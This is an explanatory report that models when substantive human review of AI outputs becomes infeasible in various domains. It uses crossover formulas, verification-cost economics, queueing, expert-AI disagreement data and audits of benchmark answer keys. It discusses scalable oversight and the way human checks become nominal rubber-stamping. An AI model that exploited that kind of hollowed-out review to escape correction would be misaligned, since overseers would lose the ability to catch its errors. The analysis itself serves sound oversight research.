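# Forecasting when human review of AI outputs stops being feasible, by domain

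## What human review is and when it counts as infeasible

In human review of AI outputs, a person with relevant expertise examines something an AI system has produced and can accept, correct or reject it before anyone uses it. The output may be software, a mathematical proof, a protein design, a research paper or a diagnosis. The practice is older than AI. Engineers read one another's code, journals send papers to referees, and senior doctors check the work of junior ones. Lawmakers have since adopted it as a safeguard in the European Union's AI Act. The European Commission's text of *Article 14* requires providers to build high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can interpret an output and disregard, override or reverse it.

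Human review works as a safeguard only while people can keep up, and AI agents, which carry out long, multi-step tasks with little human direction, are making that harder. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, note that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. Anthropic also estimates that its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026, meaning that Claude completed most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervised and approved. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code, describes the stage the company is now approaching as one in which hundreds to thousands of agents run at once and people check only the exceptions.

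Whether anyone can still review work that arrives at this rate depends a good deal on what one is willing to call a review.

### What reviewers do and what review is for

A reviewer has to understand the output, compare it with some standard, and decide. Code review shows these steps most clearly because the tools record them. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) describes a process that starts when an author submits a pull request, which is a proposed change to code. The author or a software tool picks reviewers, who inspect the changed lines and write comments. The author revises, and the reviewers accept the change, reject it or wait for another round.

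Most of the difficulty of review lies in understanding the work being reviewed. For *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (2013), Bacchelli and Bird observed 17 developers at Microsoft, sorted 570 review comments by type, and surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers. They found that understanding the change and its context was the key to any review. This makes sense, because a reviewer who does not know why the author did something cannot tell whether it was a mistake or a deliberate choice.

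Discussions of what review is for usually start with the same study. Managers and programmers said their main reason for review was to find defects, yet only a small proportion of the comments concerned defects, and those were mostly minor logic errors. Reviews did reliably spread knowledge around the team. *The End of Code Review* (2026) draws on such findings to argue that coding agents can replace human inspection, since it seldom caught deep faults. But if the main benefit of review is that people come to understand the system, a team that gives it up will gradually have fewer people able to judge new changes.

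Review also settles who is accountable for the result. The respondents in *Quo Vadis, Code Review?* (2025) expected people to keep reviewing AI-generated code partly because a tool cannot bear responsibility. Tate and Yang note in *‘Like drinking from a firehose’* that the law treats generative AI tools as property, which can owe no duties, so accountability falls on people. Review can continue to serve this purpose after it stops serving the others, because people can still be blamed for outputs they signed off on without reading. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) call the result an illusion of human control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it.

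### Substantive and nominal review

A *substantive review* leaves evidence of examination, such as a written comment, a correction or a reproduced result. A *nominal review* is an approval by someone who did not examine the output closely enough to catch an error. The number of approvals is a poor measure of human review because it includes nominal reviews.

An extreme case of nominal review predates the current generation of AI. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had denied over 300,000 payment requests in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A simple algorithm flagged mismatches between diagnosis and treatment, and the doctors signed the denials in batches. Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and disputed that its doctors denied claims without examining them.

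The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data-protection regulator, has set out what human review of automated decisions about people should involve. Its draft guidance *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) calls for a trained person with authority to change the decision to weigh the relevant data before the decision takes effect. Organisations should also record what that person did. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* applies the test to recruitment, using the example of a hiring manager who receives candidates scored red, amber or green by a tool. The manager reads the green applications properly but glances at the red ones before rejecting them, so the red applications have not had meaningful human involvement, while the green ones have. Whether review is substantive therefore has to be judged case by case, whatever the official process and however conscientious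 the reviewer. The quantity worth tracking is the *human-checked share*, the fraction of outputs that receive substantive human review.

Besides haste, *automation bias* can make review nominal. This is the tendency to accept a machine's answer when one's own judgment or other evidence should have overruled it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) separates two kinds of resulting error: people follow wrong advice, or they miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. According to *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026), the danger is greatest when the person is short of time, the task is demanding and the system seems authoritative. Much reviewing happens under these conditions. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) adds the problem of approval fatigue, in which users who must repeatedly approve an agent's next step stop paying close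 attention to what they approve.

A *machine check* is a test of correctness that runs without human judgment. Examples include compilers, test suites, and Lean, a programming language and proof checker that verifies every step of a mathematical proof. Machine checks can be far more dependable than people, but each covers only what somebody has specified. An AI model that comments on another model's work is not a human reviewer either, and unlike a proof checker, it can misjudge.

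### Three limits

Review becomes infeasible in three ways. At the *volume limit*, outputs arrive faster than the available experts can substantively review them. The number they can review in a given time is their *review capacity*. At the *competence limit*, experts cannot reliably tell right outputs from wrong ones, even with ample time. At the *cost limit*, checking an output costs more than the check is worth to whoever pays for it.

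AI can produce too many pages for people to review, even when no single page is hard to judge. Tate and Yang give the example of a plausible 50-page report, which someone with a generative AI tool can produce in 15 to 30 minutes but an expert needs hours to check and repair. They estimate that the creator of a document used to do about 80% of the work and the reviewer 20%, and that the creator's share is now below 20%.

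Reviewers already encounter the competence limit in small ways. One engineer told Newman and colleagues about an AI-written fix to a mail program that solved the reported problem but broke the way everyone views mail "like 99% of the time". The team noticed only after the change had gone in. Someone who knew the product better might have foreseen this, so it was a local failure of competence. Review reaches the full competence limit when no available expert would have foreseen the problem.

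Former Cigna executives said that an ordinary denial, which involved a nurse and a doctor, could cost a few hundred dollars to process. Cigna's records show that in 2014 it was paying every claim for a certain nerve test without looking at the file. The company estimated that automatic denials would turn down more than 17,800 of these claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 a denial, so proper review would have lost money. Its doctors were competent to judge the claims and it could have hired more of them, but it had no financial reason to.

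Cost and volume limits are easy to confuse because money buys more reviewers, up to a point. If paying more would supply the missing reviewers, the obstacle is cost, and cheaper checks or heavier liability for errors may remove it. If too few experts exist, the obstacle is volume, and the remedy is to produce less, let machine checks clear the easy cases, or train more people, which is slow. Neither money nor time helps with the competence limit, so the output itself has to become easier to judge, perhaps by breaking it into smaller steps, running an experiment, or recasting it in a form that a machine can check.

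The limits can arrive in any order. Bodkin and colleagues expect volume to overwhelm oversight of AI research long before AI produces work beyond expert understanding. At Cigna, cost was the first limit reached. In a branch of mathematics with five living specialists, a single strange proof could exceed their competence even though they had ample time to review it. Reaching one limit can also bring another closer, because people who hand over work when there is too much of it may become less able to judge it. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers who learned a new programming library with AI help were worse at reading code and finding faults in it.

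AI researchers mostly approach the competence limit through *scalable oversight*, which Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, define as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform us on most of the skills a task requires. In their experiment, people who could chat with an unreliable AI assistant did substantially better on hard tasks than the assistant alone or the same people unaided. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes two other proposals, giving the weaker overseer more computing power and having strong systems debate each other, but cautions that they might not scale to superhuman systems. Engels (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how often a chain of AI overseers, each supervising a stronger one, would succeed across a gap of 400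 points on a chess-style rating of general capability. The estimated success rate was 51.7% in a debate game and between 9.4% and 13.5% in three other games, with lower rates against still stronger systems. Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case of a leading laboratory using such protocols in production, and of no literature on spreading human oversight across large volumes of AI output.

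### Four hard cases

Suppose an engineer approves 60 changes a day without comment, or 300 a week. The median developer in the survey by Newman and colleagues spends six to ten hours a week on review, and even ten hours would allow only two minutes per change. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that the median AI-authored change at the company studied was 66 lines long. Two minutes is enough to read 66 lines once, but hardly enough to work out what else in the program depends on them, so these approvals count as nominal. This rule will misclassify some approvals by careful readers who found nothing to say. It will also miss some nominal approvals, because a comment no longer proves that a person wrote it. Of the developers whom Newman and colleagues asked about their use of AI in review, 23% said they let it post comments automatically and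 unedited.

If a computer has verified a proof that nobody has read, the proof has had a machine check but no human review, so it adds nothing to the human-checked share. This hardly matters for the validity of its steps. People still need to confirm that the formal statement matches what the mathematicians meant, which is a much shorter job and counts as substantive review of the statement. Review is also meant to spread understanding, and a machine check does not do that. It would be odd to call review infeasible here merely because nobody needed it for correctness, so a low human-checked share is alarming only where there is no adequate machine check.

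A harder case is the doctor who signs a correct diagnosis without being able to reconstruct the reasoning behind it. The review worked only if this doctor would have noticed a wrong diagnosis. Getting the right answer doesn't show that, because the diagnosis would have been just as right without the signature. Gaube and colleagues hold that people can intervene only if they understand enough to recognise when they need to, and by that standard the signature is nominal. But a doctor who can't reconstruct the machine's reasoning can still review the diagnosis substantively by ordering an independent test and comparing the results, which gives a real chance of catching an error.

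Last, suppose a manager thoroughly checks one report in fifty, so the human-checked share is 2%. The ICO's guidance rejects ad hoc spot-checking for significant decisions about people, since the unchecked decisions have had no human involvement. Sampling still helps the manager estimate how often the system that writes the reports makes errors. If the manager draws 100 reports at random from 5,000 and finds no errors, the true error rate is probably below 3%, at the usual 95% confidence. Nearly 150 faulty reports could still have gone out. Gaube and colleagues call this kind of supervision systemic oversight and distinguish it from real-time oversight, which stops individual outputs.

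### Why infeasibility needs a threshold

Human review usually declines gradually, so a forecast of when it ends must specify the minimum acceptable level of review and the errors it should catch. *AI Is Still So Riddled With Errors* (Wilkins, 2026) reports on an essay by Karen Feigh, a professor of cognitive engineering, who observes that people generally know when they have finished making something, but that it is less obvious when to stop checking. The checker does not know whether an error exists or what form it might take. Without a standard of error, even a glance could be called a review, and reviewers could never establish that they had finished.

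A little arithmetic shows what is at stake. Let *p* be the fraction of outputs that contain a serious error, *s* the human-checked share, and *d* the fraction of those errors that a substantive review catches. If reviewers choose what to read without knowing where the errors are, and reject or correct every error they find, the fraction of outputs that go into use with an error is

*p* × (1 − *s* × *d*).

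If, for illustration, 4% of outputs are faulty (*p*) and review catches 60% of the faulty outputs it covers (*d*), then 1.6% of outputs go out faulty when everything is reviewed. That rises to 2.8% when half are reviewed and 3.76% when a tenth are, barely below the 4% with no review.

Two thresholds are fairly natural, and each gives a *crossover date* for a domain. A domain crosses the first when fewer than half of its outputs receive substantive human review. From then on, most outputs are used without that review, and even perfect reviewers would miss most errors unless they could tell in advance which outputs were likely to contain them. A domain crosses the second when fewer than a tenth of its outputs receive substantive review, at which point review has become sampling.

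The choice of measure can matter as much as the threshold. At the company that He and colleagues studied, 68% of changes still had some human review by the end of the study, but only about 21% had a human-written comment, down from about 39% at the start. The company therefore stayed above the first threshold if any human review counts, but was already below it when the study began if only written comments count.

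Both thresholds concern *s*, but the competence limit shows up in *d*, which can fall towards zero while reviewers still comment on every output. Each domain's forecast date therefore needs to be accompanied by a measure of how often its experts catch the errors that matter there when given enough time.

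## How growth rates and checking costs set the date

A domain's crossover date depends on how much spare review capacity it has now and how much faster output is growing than review capacity. The calculation is simple, but choosing the inputs is harder. Review can also end well before experts run out of hours if checking costs too much.

### The crossover formula

Suppose that a domain produces *G* outputs a month, that a substantive review takes *k* expert hours, and that the available experts have *V* hours a month for reviewing. To review everything they would need *k* × *G* hours, so the human-checked share is

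*s* = *V* / (*k* × *G*),

with a ceiling of 1. The ratio on the right, *C*, can be higher than 1. At *C* = 2 the experts have twice the hours they need.

Now let output grow at rate *g* and expert hours at rate *v*, while better tools shorten the time per item at rate *r*. The ratio then shrinks at the rate *g* − *v* − *r*, and the time it takes to fall from its starting value *C*₀ to a threshold *C* is

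*t* = ln(*C*₀ / *C*) / (*g* − *v* − *r*).

These rates compound continuously, so something that doubles every *T* years grows at a rate of ln 2 / *T*. If the denominator is zero or negative, the ratio never falls and there is no crossover date. In *Flow-by-Flow*, Naito (2026) derives an equivalent formula for institutions such as patent offices and courts, where anyone may submit work and a person must be accountable for the decision.

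In a hypothetical case, experts start with twice the hours they need to review every output. Output doubles every 6 months, expert hours double every 24 months, and the time to review each item stays the same. Over 24 months, output doubles four times and expert hours double once, so the ratio of available to needed hours halves three times, or once every 8 months. The experts can review everything for the first 8 months, but only half of the output by month 16. During those first 8 months, the only sign of trouble is that they have fewer spare hours.

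| Change to the example | Full coverage ends | Share falls to a half | Share falls to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 months | 16 months | 35 months |
| Review becomes twice as fast, once | 16 months | 24 months | 43 months |
| Expert hours double every 12 months | 12 months | 24 months | 52 months |
| Output doubles every 9 months | 14 months | 29 months | 62 months |
| Time per item halves every 8 months | never | never | never |

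A tool that doubles the speed of review delays the crossover by only 8 months, and so does a one-time doubling of the number of reviewers. Naito calculates the same effect for slower growth. If the total load grows at 30% a year and capacity is fixed, doubling capacity postpones the crossover by 2.6 years, and permanently removing 95% of the load postpones it by 11.4 years. Only a lasting change in the growth rates can prevent the crossover. Hiring usually adds a roughly constant number of people each year, and Naito proves that capacity growing in this way eventually falls behind any load that compounds.

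The forecast dates are sensitive to errors in the estimated rates. If output doubles every 9 months but a forecaster assumes 6, they would predict half coverage in 16 months instead of 29. When the rates nearly cancel, a small error in any of them can move the date by many years.

The time per item may also rise, which makes *r* negative. Naito expects this where an institution limits the number of submissions, because applicants with AI tools can put more claims, pages and references into each one. Nobody has measured how fast the time per item rises. Naito's simulation, in which reviewers fall behind after a median of five years, uses assumed growth rates and does not forecast any particular domain.

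### The share that machines can check

So far every check has been human work. Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, adds a share *m* of the checking that machines can do at any volume:

checked share = *m* + (1 − *m*) × *V* / (*k* × *G*),

again with a ceiling of 1, where *k* now counts only the human hours per item. In Gan's example, machines do a fifth of the checking and the experts have half the hours they need for the rest, so the checked share is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. If output doubles and the experts' hours do not change, it falls to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.4. The whole loss is on the human side, which drops from 0.4 to 0.2. If machines could do all of the checking, the share would stay at 1 however much output grew.

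A small *m* delays the date only slightly. With *m* at 0.2 and the growth rates of the earlier example, the combined share falls to a half after about 19 months instead of 16. If *m* is above a half, the combined share never falls that low. It therefore matters whether machines can do most of a domain's checking or only some of it.

The calculation can make a domain look better checked than it is, because *m* is a share of the checking and not necessarily of the outputs. If a compiler does a fifth of the checking on every program, no program has been fully checked, and the unchecked part may contain the serious mistakes. Gan notes that the equation describes only capacity. It does not show the error rate of unchecked work or how reviewers divide their attention, and it predicts a falling share only if cheaper production leads to more output.

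### What a check costs

The crossover formula counts hours and ignores who pays for them. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, model the money. They compare the cost of having AI do a task with the cost of verifying the result. In slightly simplified notation, the first is

cost to automate = *H* / (*K* × (*A* + *P*)).

*H* is the task's information entropy, a stand-in for how many things one would have to measure to do it well. *K* is computing power, *A* is public knowledge, and *P* is proprietary knowledge such as a firm's records of unusual cases. More computing power or more recorded knowledge makes automation cheaper. The second cost is

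cost to verify = *w* × *F* / *E*.

Here *w* is the expert's wage, *E* is the expert's experience, and *F* is the feedback delay, the time until the outcome shows whether the output was right. This delay is milliseconds for a compiler error and years for a venture capital investment.

Catalini and colleagues treat delay as a cost, even though the expert does not spend those years reading. They reason that whoever approves an output remains responsible for it until the truth comes out, and wants to be paid for that risk. Experience helps because a seasoned expert can often foresee how something will turn out, but it also raises the wage. If wages rise faster than experience does, the most experienced reviewers are quicker but still cost more per check. For example, if the wage grows with experience to the power of 1.5, an expert with four times the experience earns eight times as much and needs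 a quarter of the time, so the check costs twice as much.

A task is worth automating when the cost to automate is below the human wage for it. It is worth verifying when the cost to verify is below a budget *B*, the most that anyone will pay for the check. These two comparisons divide work into four zones:

| | Check fits the budget | Check exceeds the budget |
|---|---|---|
| **AI is cheaper than a person** | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
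| **AI costs more than a person** | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

Catalini and colleagues treat protein folding and new mathematical proofs as easy to verify, because people can confirm the answer without understanding how the machine reached it. In their view, checking most work whose results take several years to appear, such as corporate strategy, would exceed any realistic budget. As computing gets cheaper, tasks move from the bottom row of the table to the top. Nothing comparable moves them from right to left, so the runaway risk zone grows. Losing the junior work that trains future experts would push more tasks to the right.

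The runaway risk zone is the cost limit in economic terms, but the model is incomplete as a way of finding dates. Its verification equation has no separate term for reading time, so a 5-page report and a 500-page report on the same question cost the same to check if the truth emerges at the same time. A usable estimate would add the wage multiplied by *k*. Catalini and colleagues also do not estimate the quantities in their equations, so the equations show the direction of change but not its speed.

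### Why firms may not wait

A firm that cannot afford to check its AI's work could decline to use it. The argument that many firms will use it anyway depends on who bears the losses. In the earlier example, 4% of outputs are faulty and review catches 60% of the faults, so a check has a 2.4% chance of stopping a faulty output. If a fault costs the firm $2,000, the check is worth $48 to the firm, which will skip it at a price of $100. If the same fault also costs customers and others $8,000, the check is worth $240 to everyone combined.

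In Catalini and colleagues' model, a firm's checking budget rises with its liability and the number of agents it runs, and falls as those agents become better aligned with what people intend. As liability approaches zero, so does the budget. Long feedback delays make this worse because revenue arrives at once and harm appears later. Competition also pushes firms to check less. In Murray's *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify*, an article for MIT Sloan, Catalini compares the unchecked work to technical debt that builds up out of sight, and says that eventually "it'll come due".

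The same model predicts that firms will keep paying for experts in health care, finance and defence, where failures are expensive for whoever deploys the system. Liability can therefore affect when a domain reaches its cost limit as much as technology does.

### Queues and limits on output

The crossover formula assumes that outputs go into use on schedule whether or not anyone has reviewed them, but they could instead wait for review. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) models review as a queue in which the average wait depends on *ρ* / (1 − *ρ*), where *ρ* is the reviewers' workload as a fraction of their capacity. This ratio is 1 at 50% load, 4 at 80% and 19 at 95%, and at full load the wait grows without bound. In the worked example, the load rises from 50% to 84% in six months, which would make the average wait more than four times as long, although the formula still gives coverage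 of 100%.

Reviewers will probably become more selective as this happens. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, a sensible reviewer checks a draft only if its apparent chance of error exceeds a threshold, and the threshold rises as the queue lengthens because each minute spent on one draft delays all the others. In one of their illustrations, risky drafts become more common, the queue grows, and the threshold climbs from about 11% to 33%. So reviewers let through drafts they would have examined when they were less busy. If real reviewers behave like this, substantive review starts to decline before *C* reaches 1, and the formula's date for the end of full coverage is too late.

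The queueing model also includes repair time in *k*, which the usual measure leaves out. In another illustration, reviewing an AI draft takes half an hour, but 15% of drafts contain an error that reviewers miss and that later takes the same team about 2.3 hours to repair. Review and repair together take an average of about 0.85 hours per draft, compared with one hour to do the job by hand. Leaving out the repairs would make every date in the worked example about six months too late.

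An organisation that runs its own agents can stop them when the review queue is full. This keeps its human-checked share at 1, but less work gets done. A forecast of its crossover date is therefore as much a prediction of what managers will decide as of when reviewers will run short. Limiting the work is harder when outsiders submit it. Naito shows that a cap on reviewers' hours protects the quality of each review, but if submissions keep compounding, either the backlog grows without limit or the institution must admit an ever smaller fraction of them. Naito exempts AI-assisted diagnosis by a fixed medical staff because the number of patients limits the number of diagnoses.

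### Whether checking can get cheaper too

Perhaps *r* will keep up with *g*. The best argument for this comes from work that a computer can verify. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes a research and engineering project in which a proof checker confirmed every mathematical claim, and reports that machine verification was worth the effort at the speed AI works. Checking, traditionally an overhead, made the AI's output usable. This is good evidence for fields where people can state exactly what they want proved, which are the fields where *m* is already high.

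Elsewhere the two costs may not fall together. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) argues that a better generator lets one person produce many more plausible papers, while a better checker still has to check each paper separately. This alone does not show that the costs will diverge, since a machine can also check papers in parallel. The difficulty is greater for human reviewers, whose reading speed is limited. To hold coverage steady in the worked example, the time per item would have to halve every 8 months, and in about four years a one-hour review would shrink to less than a minute, which is too short to examine much. Sustaining an *r* that large therefore means giving people something much smaller to review, or handing the check to another AI, which may share the first one's errors.

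*Beyond Code Generation* (2026) proposes tracking a "verification tax" in software, which is the cost of automated tests, review, security checks and rework divided by the cost of generating the code. A falling ratio would be encouraging if quality held up. But it could also mean that people had stopped reading the code, so it should be tracked alongside a measure of the errors that get past these checks.

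Much output may not need review. An agent that writes ten versions of a program and discards nine adds only one item to *G*, because people use only one. Reviewers may also be able to predict where errors are likely. If half of the faulty outputs lie in a recognisable tenth of the total, reviewing that tenth prevents as many errors as reviewing a random half. A domain with such warning signs could cross both thresholds and be no less safe than one that had crossed neither. This depends on the signs being reliable, which someone has to test by reviewing a sample of the outputs that looked safe.

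### The work of specifying

Even if checking took no effort and was always right, people would still have to say what the AI should produce. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) divides the human effort in a task into specifying it, verifying the result, correcting errors and breaking the task into pieces. A task consists of many small decisions, and its *novelty* is the fraction for which the AI cannot predict what the person wants. The person has to make those decisions. For example, someone has to decide what a program is for, even if a test can show that it meets its specification.

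Liang concludes that better agents reduce the human effort per decision, but a task twice as large still takes about twice the human work. In a simulation with 30% novelty, a more capable agent cuts human effort from 0.84 to 0.36 units per decision. Specification takes 0.30 units with either agent, which is about a third of the human work with the weaker agent and most of it with the stronger one.

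Liang acknowledges that the proportional growth is mostly built into the assumptions. It would not hold if one general instruction settled many later decisions, or if the agent learned the person's preferences as it worked. A goal that someone can state completely and test automatically may need only a fixed amount of human effort, however large the task.

Because the people who specify work are often the people who review it, specification has two opposite effects on the crossover. It makes review coverage fall faster as output grows, but it also limits how far output can grow. A team with 40 hours a week that needs one hour to specify an output and three to review it can specify and review 10 outputs. If it commissions 20, specifying them takes 20 hours and leaves time to review only a third, whereas the crossover formula, with reviewing time fixed at 30 hours, would give half. At 40 outputs,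 the team has no time left to review any or to commission more. The limit loosens as agents do more from a single instruction, and a team whose every request produces a hundred outputs would hardly notice it.

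## What disagreement between experts and AI shows about reviewers

The crossover formula treats every hour of substantive review as equally useful, but an hour is useful only if the reviewer can tell right outputs from wrong ones. Experts lose that ability at the competence limit, and they seldom notice losing it. They do notice when they disagree with the AI, and the usual rule is that the expert then prevails. That rule is sound only if the expert is right in most of those disagreements.

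### A worked disagreement

Suppose an AI answers yes-or-no questions correctly 90% of the time and an expert does so 70% of the time. Their errors are independent, so the expert is no more likely to be wrong on the questions the AI gets wrong. Out of 100 questions, the expected results are:

| | Expert right | Expert wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **AI right** | 63 | 27 |
| **AI wrong** | 7 | 3 |

The expert and the AI disagree on 34 questions, and the AI is right on 27 (79%) of them. If the expert's answer is always final, the expert corrects 7 errors but introduces 27, and accuracy falls from 90% to 70%.

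Whether the expert's and the AI's errors are independent matters less here than one might expect. Even if the expert were right on all 10 questions the AI got wrong, the two would disagree on 40 questions, and the AI would be right on 30 of them. Always siding with the expert gives 70% accuracy however the errors overlap.

An expert who is right 70% of the time is realistic. *AI Model Evaluations*, a catalogue by the independent AI model tester Artificial Analysis, puts the accuracy of experts with PhDs at 65% on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. Skilled non-experts scored 34%, even with web access.

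The expert's opinion is still informative in the worked case. When the expert and the AI agree, they are right 63 times out of 66, and 7 of the AI's 10 errors are among the 34 disagreements. An organisation could therefore re-examine the cases where they disagree and settle them using a method more reliable than either opinion.

### What a useful reviewer needs

Most reviewers do not answer the question afresh. They look at the AI's answer and accept or reject it. Let *a* be the probability that the AI is right, *d* the fraction of wrong answers that the reviewer catches, and *f* the fraction of correct answers that the reviewer wrongly rejects. The earlier calculation of how many errors go into use included *d* but left out *f*. Review gains (1 − *a*) × *d* and loses *a* × *f*, so it improves accuracy only when

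*d* / *f* > *a* / (1 − *a*).

The right-hand side is 9 when the AI is right 90% of the time and 99 when it is right 99% of the time. For a reviewer who catches 60% of errors, this leaves little room for false alarms:

| AI accuracy | Ratio *d* / *f* must exceed | Most correct answers the reviewer can reject |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.3 | 25.7% |
| 90% | 9 | 6.7% |
| 96% | 24 | 2.5% |
| 99% | 99 | 0.6% |
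| 99.9% | 999 | 0.06% |

The expert in the worked case catches 70% of errors and rejects 30% of correct answers, a ratio of 2.3, which is far too low. But a person who could answer only 70% of the questions alone might still review well by objecting only when sure of a mistake. If that person catches 30% of errors and rejects 1% of correct answers, the ratio is 30. Review then raises the accuracy of a 90% accurate AI to 92.1%, but the same reviewer lowers a 99% accurate AI to 98.3%, because there are fewer errors to catch and more correct answers to wrongly reject.

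The condition assumes that reviewers replace every caught error with a right answer and that every rejected correct answer is lost. Rejecting a wrong answer to a yes-or-no question reveals the right one, but rejecting a faulty program or a wrong diagnosis does not. If reviewers can repair only half of the errors they catch, the required ratio doubles. If half of the rejected correct answers are restored on appeal, the ratio halves. If a rejection only triggers a reliable second look, false alarms take time but don't reduce accuracy.

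Finally, it assumes that both kinds of mistake do equal harm. If letting a wrong answer through does ten times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the ratio needed at 99% accuracy falls from 99 to 9.9. If it does a hundred times as much harm, the ratio needed falls just below 1, which a reviewer could meet by tossing a coin. But rejecting every answer would then do better than tossing a coin, so the sensible decision is not to use the AI for the task.

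### How often experts agree with each other

Organisations rarely know their reviewers' *d* and *f*. It is more common to measure how often two experts reach the same verdict. OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) provides the widest such comparison across occupations. It drew tasks from the real work of professionals in 44 occupations, and each task would take a professional seven hours on average. For 220 of these tasks, experts in the relevant occupation ranked unlabelled work by people and AI models. Each comparison took over an hour on average, so haste does not explain the results.

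Two experts agreed 70.8% of the time, with half credit given when one declared a tie and the other picked a winner. Graders who picked winners at random would score 50%. If one piece of work in each pair really was better, and experts erred independently and never declared ties, 70.8% agreement would mean that each expert picked the better piece about 82% of the time. That estimate is rough, and some of the disagreement concerned style and layout, where there may be no right answer.

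Agreement was highest for the weaker models, whose output was easier for graders to tell from a professional's. Experts may find AI work harder to judge as it improves. But competent graders would also disagree about two pieces of nearly equal quality, and in that case their choice matters less.

Expert grading on this scale is expensive. Patwardhan and colleagues collected nine gradings per task for each model, or 1,980 comparisons, which is about a full working year for one person. GDPval-AA v2.1, a successor run by Artificial Analysis, replaces the experts with three AI judges, one of which blindly ranks each pair of submissions, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. This makes comparing new models affordable, but it cannot show whether experts still agree 70.8% of the time about work much better than that of 2025. An AI judge is also not a neutral replacement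 for experts. OpenAI's own automated grader agreed with experts 65.7% of the time, and less often when it graded OpenAI's more capable models.

Experts also sometimes contradict their own judgments. *WirelessMathBench-XL* (2025), a test of mathematics for wireless engineering, relied on five doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers to screen its questions. The records contain 168 cases where the same person entered more than one score for the same question, and the scores conflicted in 74 of them. Edits to a question between scorings could explain some of these conflicts. Most disagreement lay near the boundary between acceptance and rejection, where a reviewer's verdict affects the outcome.

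### Wrong answers in the answer key

Reviewers can miss errors even in the answer key of a test that specialists write and other specialists review, where human judgment should be at its most reliable. *Humanity's Last Exam* is a prominent example, with 2,500 questions chosen to be too hard for the AI models of the time. In July 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, checked the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions with one of its agents and independent experts. Ríos (2025), in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*, reports that published research contradicted about 30% of the answers and supported about 50%, while the remaining 20% depended on interpretation. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, the original reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and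 did not have to fully check its accuracy.

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) also reports audits of the test, in which experts disagreed with the answer key on 15.4% of questions overall and about 18% of those in biology, chemistry and health. The 18% rises to 25% if one dissenting expert is enough to count a question as disputed. Much of the gap between the paper's figure and FutureHouse's may therefore come from the rule for counting dissent.

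The way the makers selected questions probably raised the error rate. Suppose experts write a wrong answer key for 5% of their questions, and an AI fails 20% of the questions with a correct key. If the makers keep only questions on which the AI's answer differs from the key, they keep nearly all of the wrong keys but only a fifth of the right ones. Wrong keys then make up about 21% of the test. With a stronger AI that fails only 5% of the questions with a correct key, more than half of the remaining questions have a wrong one. Similarly, if a reviewer looks only at cases where an expert and a very accurate AI disagree, many of them will be the expert's mistakes.

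In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited all 2,500 questions. Outside experts judged each question, answer and explanation, and several AI models attempted each question eight times. A second group of experts then passed 668 questions (27%) unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. The remaining 73% did not all have wrong answers, since some had a correct answer with a faulty explanation.

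One revised question was about speculative decoding, a technique in which one language model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each piece. It asked what share of the draft the second model should be expected to accept if both models are the same. The original answer was below 100%, because different calculations on the same chip can round numbers differently. The auditors changed it to exactly 100%, which is what the theory implies. An engineer who had watched the software run might reasonably defend the original answer, so even this correction depends partly on what the question meant.

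Models scored far higher after the revisions. On the questions whose wording or answer had changed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 rose from 14% to 52% and DeepSeek-V3.2 from 8% to 47%. Many apparent AI errors had been errors in the test. However, the experts saw the models' answers before deciding what to fix, so scores would also have risen if the experts had deferred to the models too readily.

The auditors' ability to judge answers varied by subject. Among the mathematics questions that did not pass at once, they confirmed 60% of the answers and found 37% wrong, so they could nearly always decide. In physics, engineering and the humanities, they confirmed fewer than 30% and marked roughly two-thirds to three-quarters as uncertain. Zhai and colleagues used that label when, for example, experts could not resolve a disagreement or the answer required knowledge the team lacked. Such questions were at the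 limit of these reviewers' competence, though a better-matched specialist might settle some of them.

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, which created *Humanity's Last Exam*, have since produced HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 questions, half testing reasoning and half testing knowledge, which they refined with help from research communities. They may have left questions out for reasons other than error, so the smaller size is not itself a measure of error.

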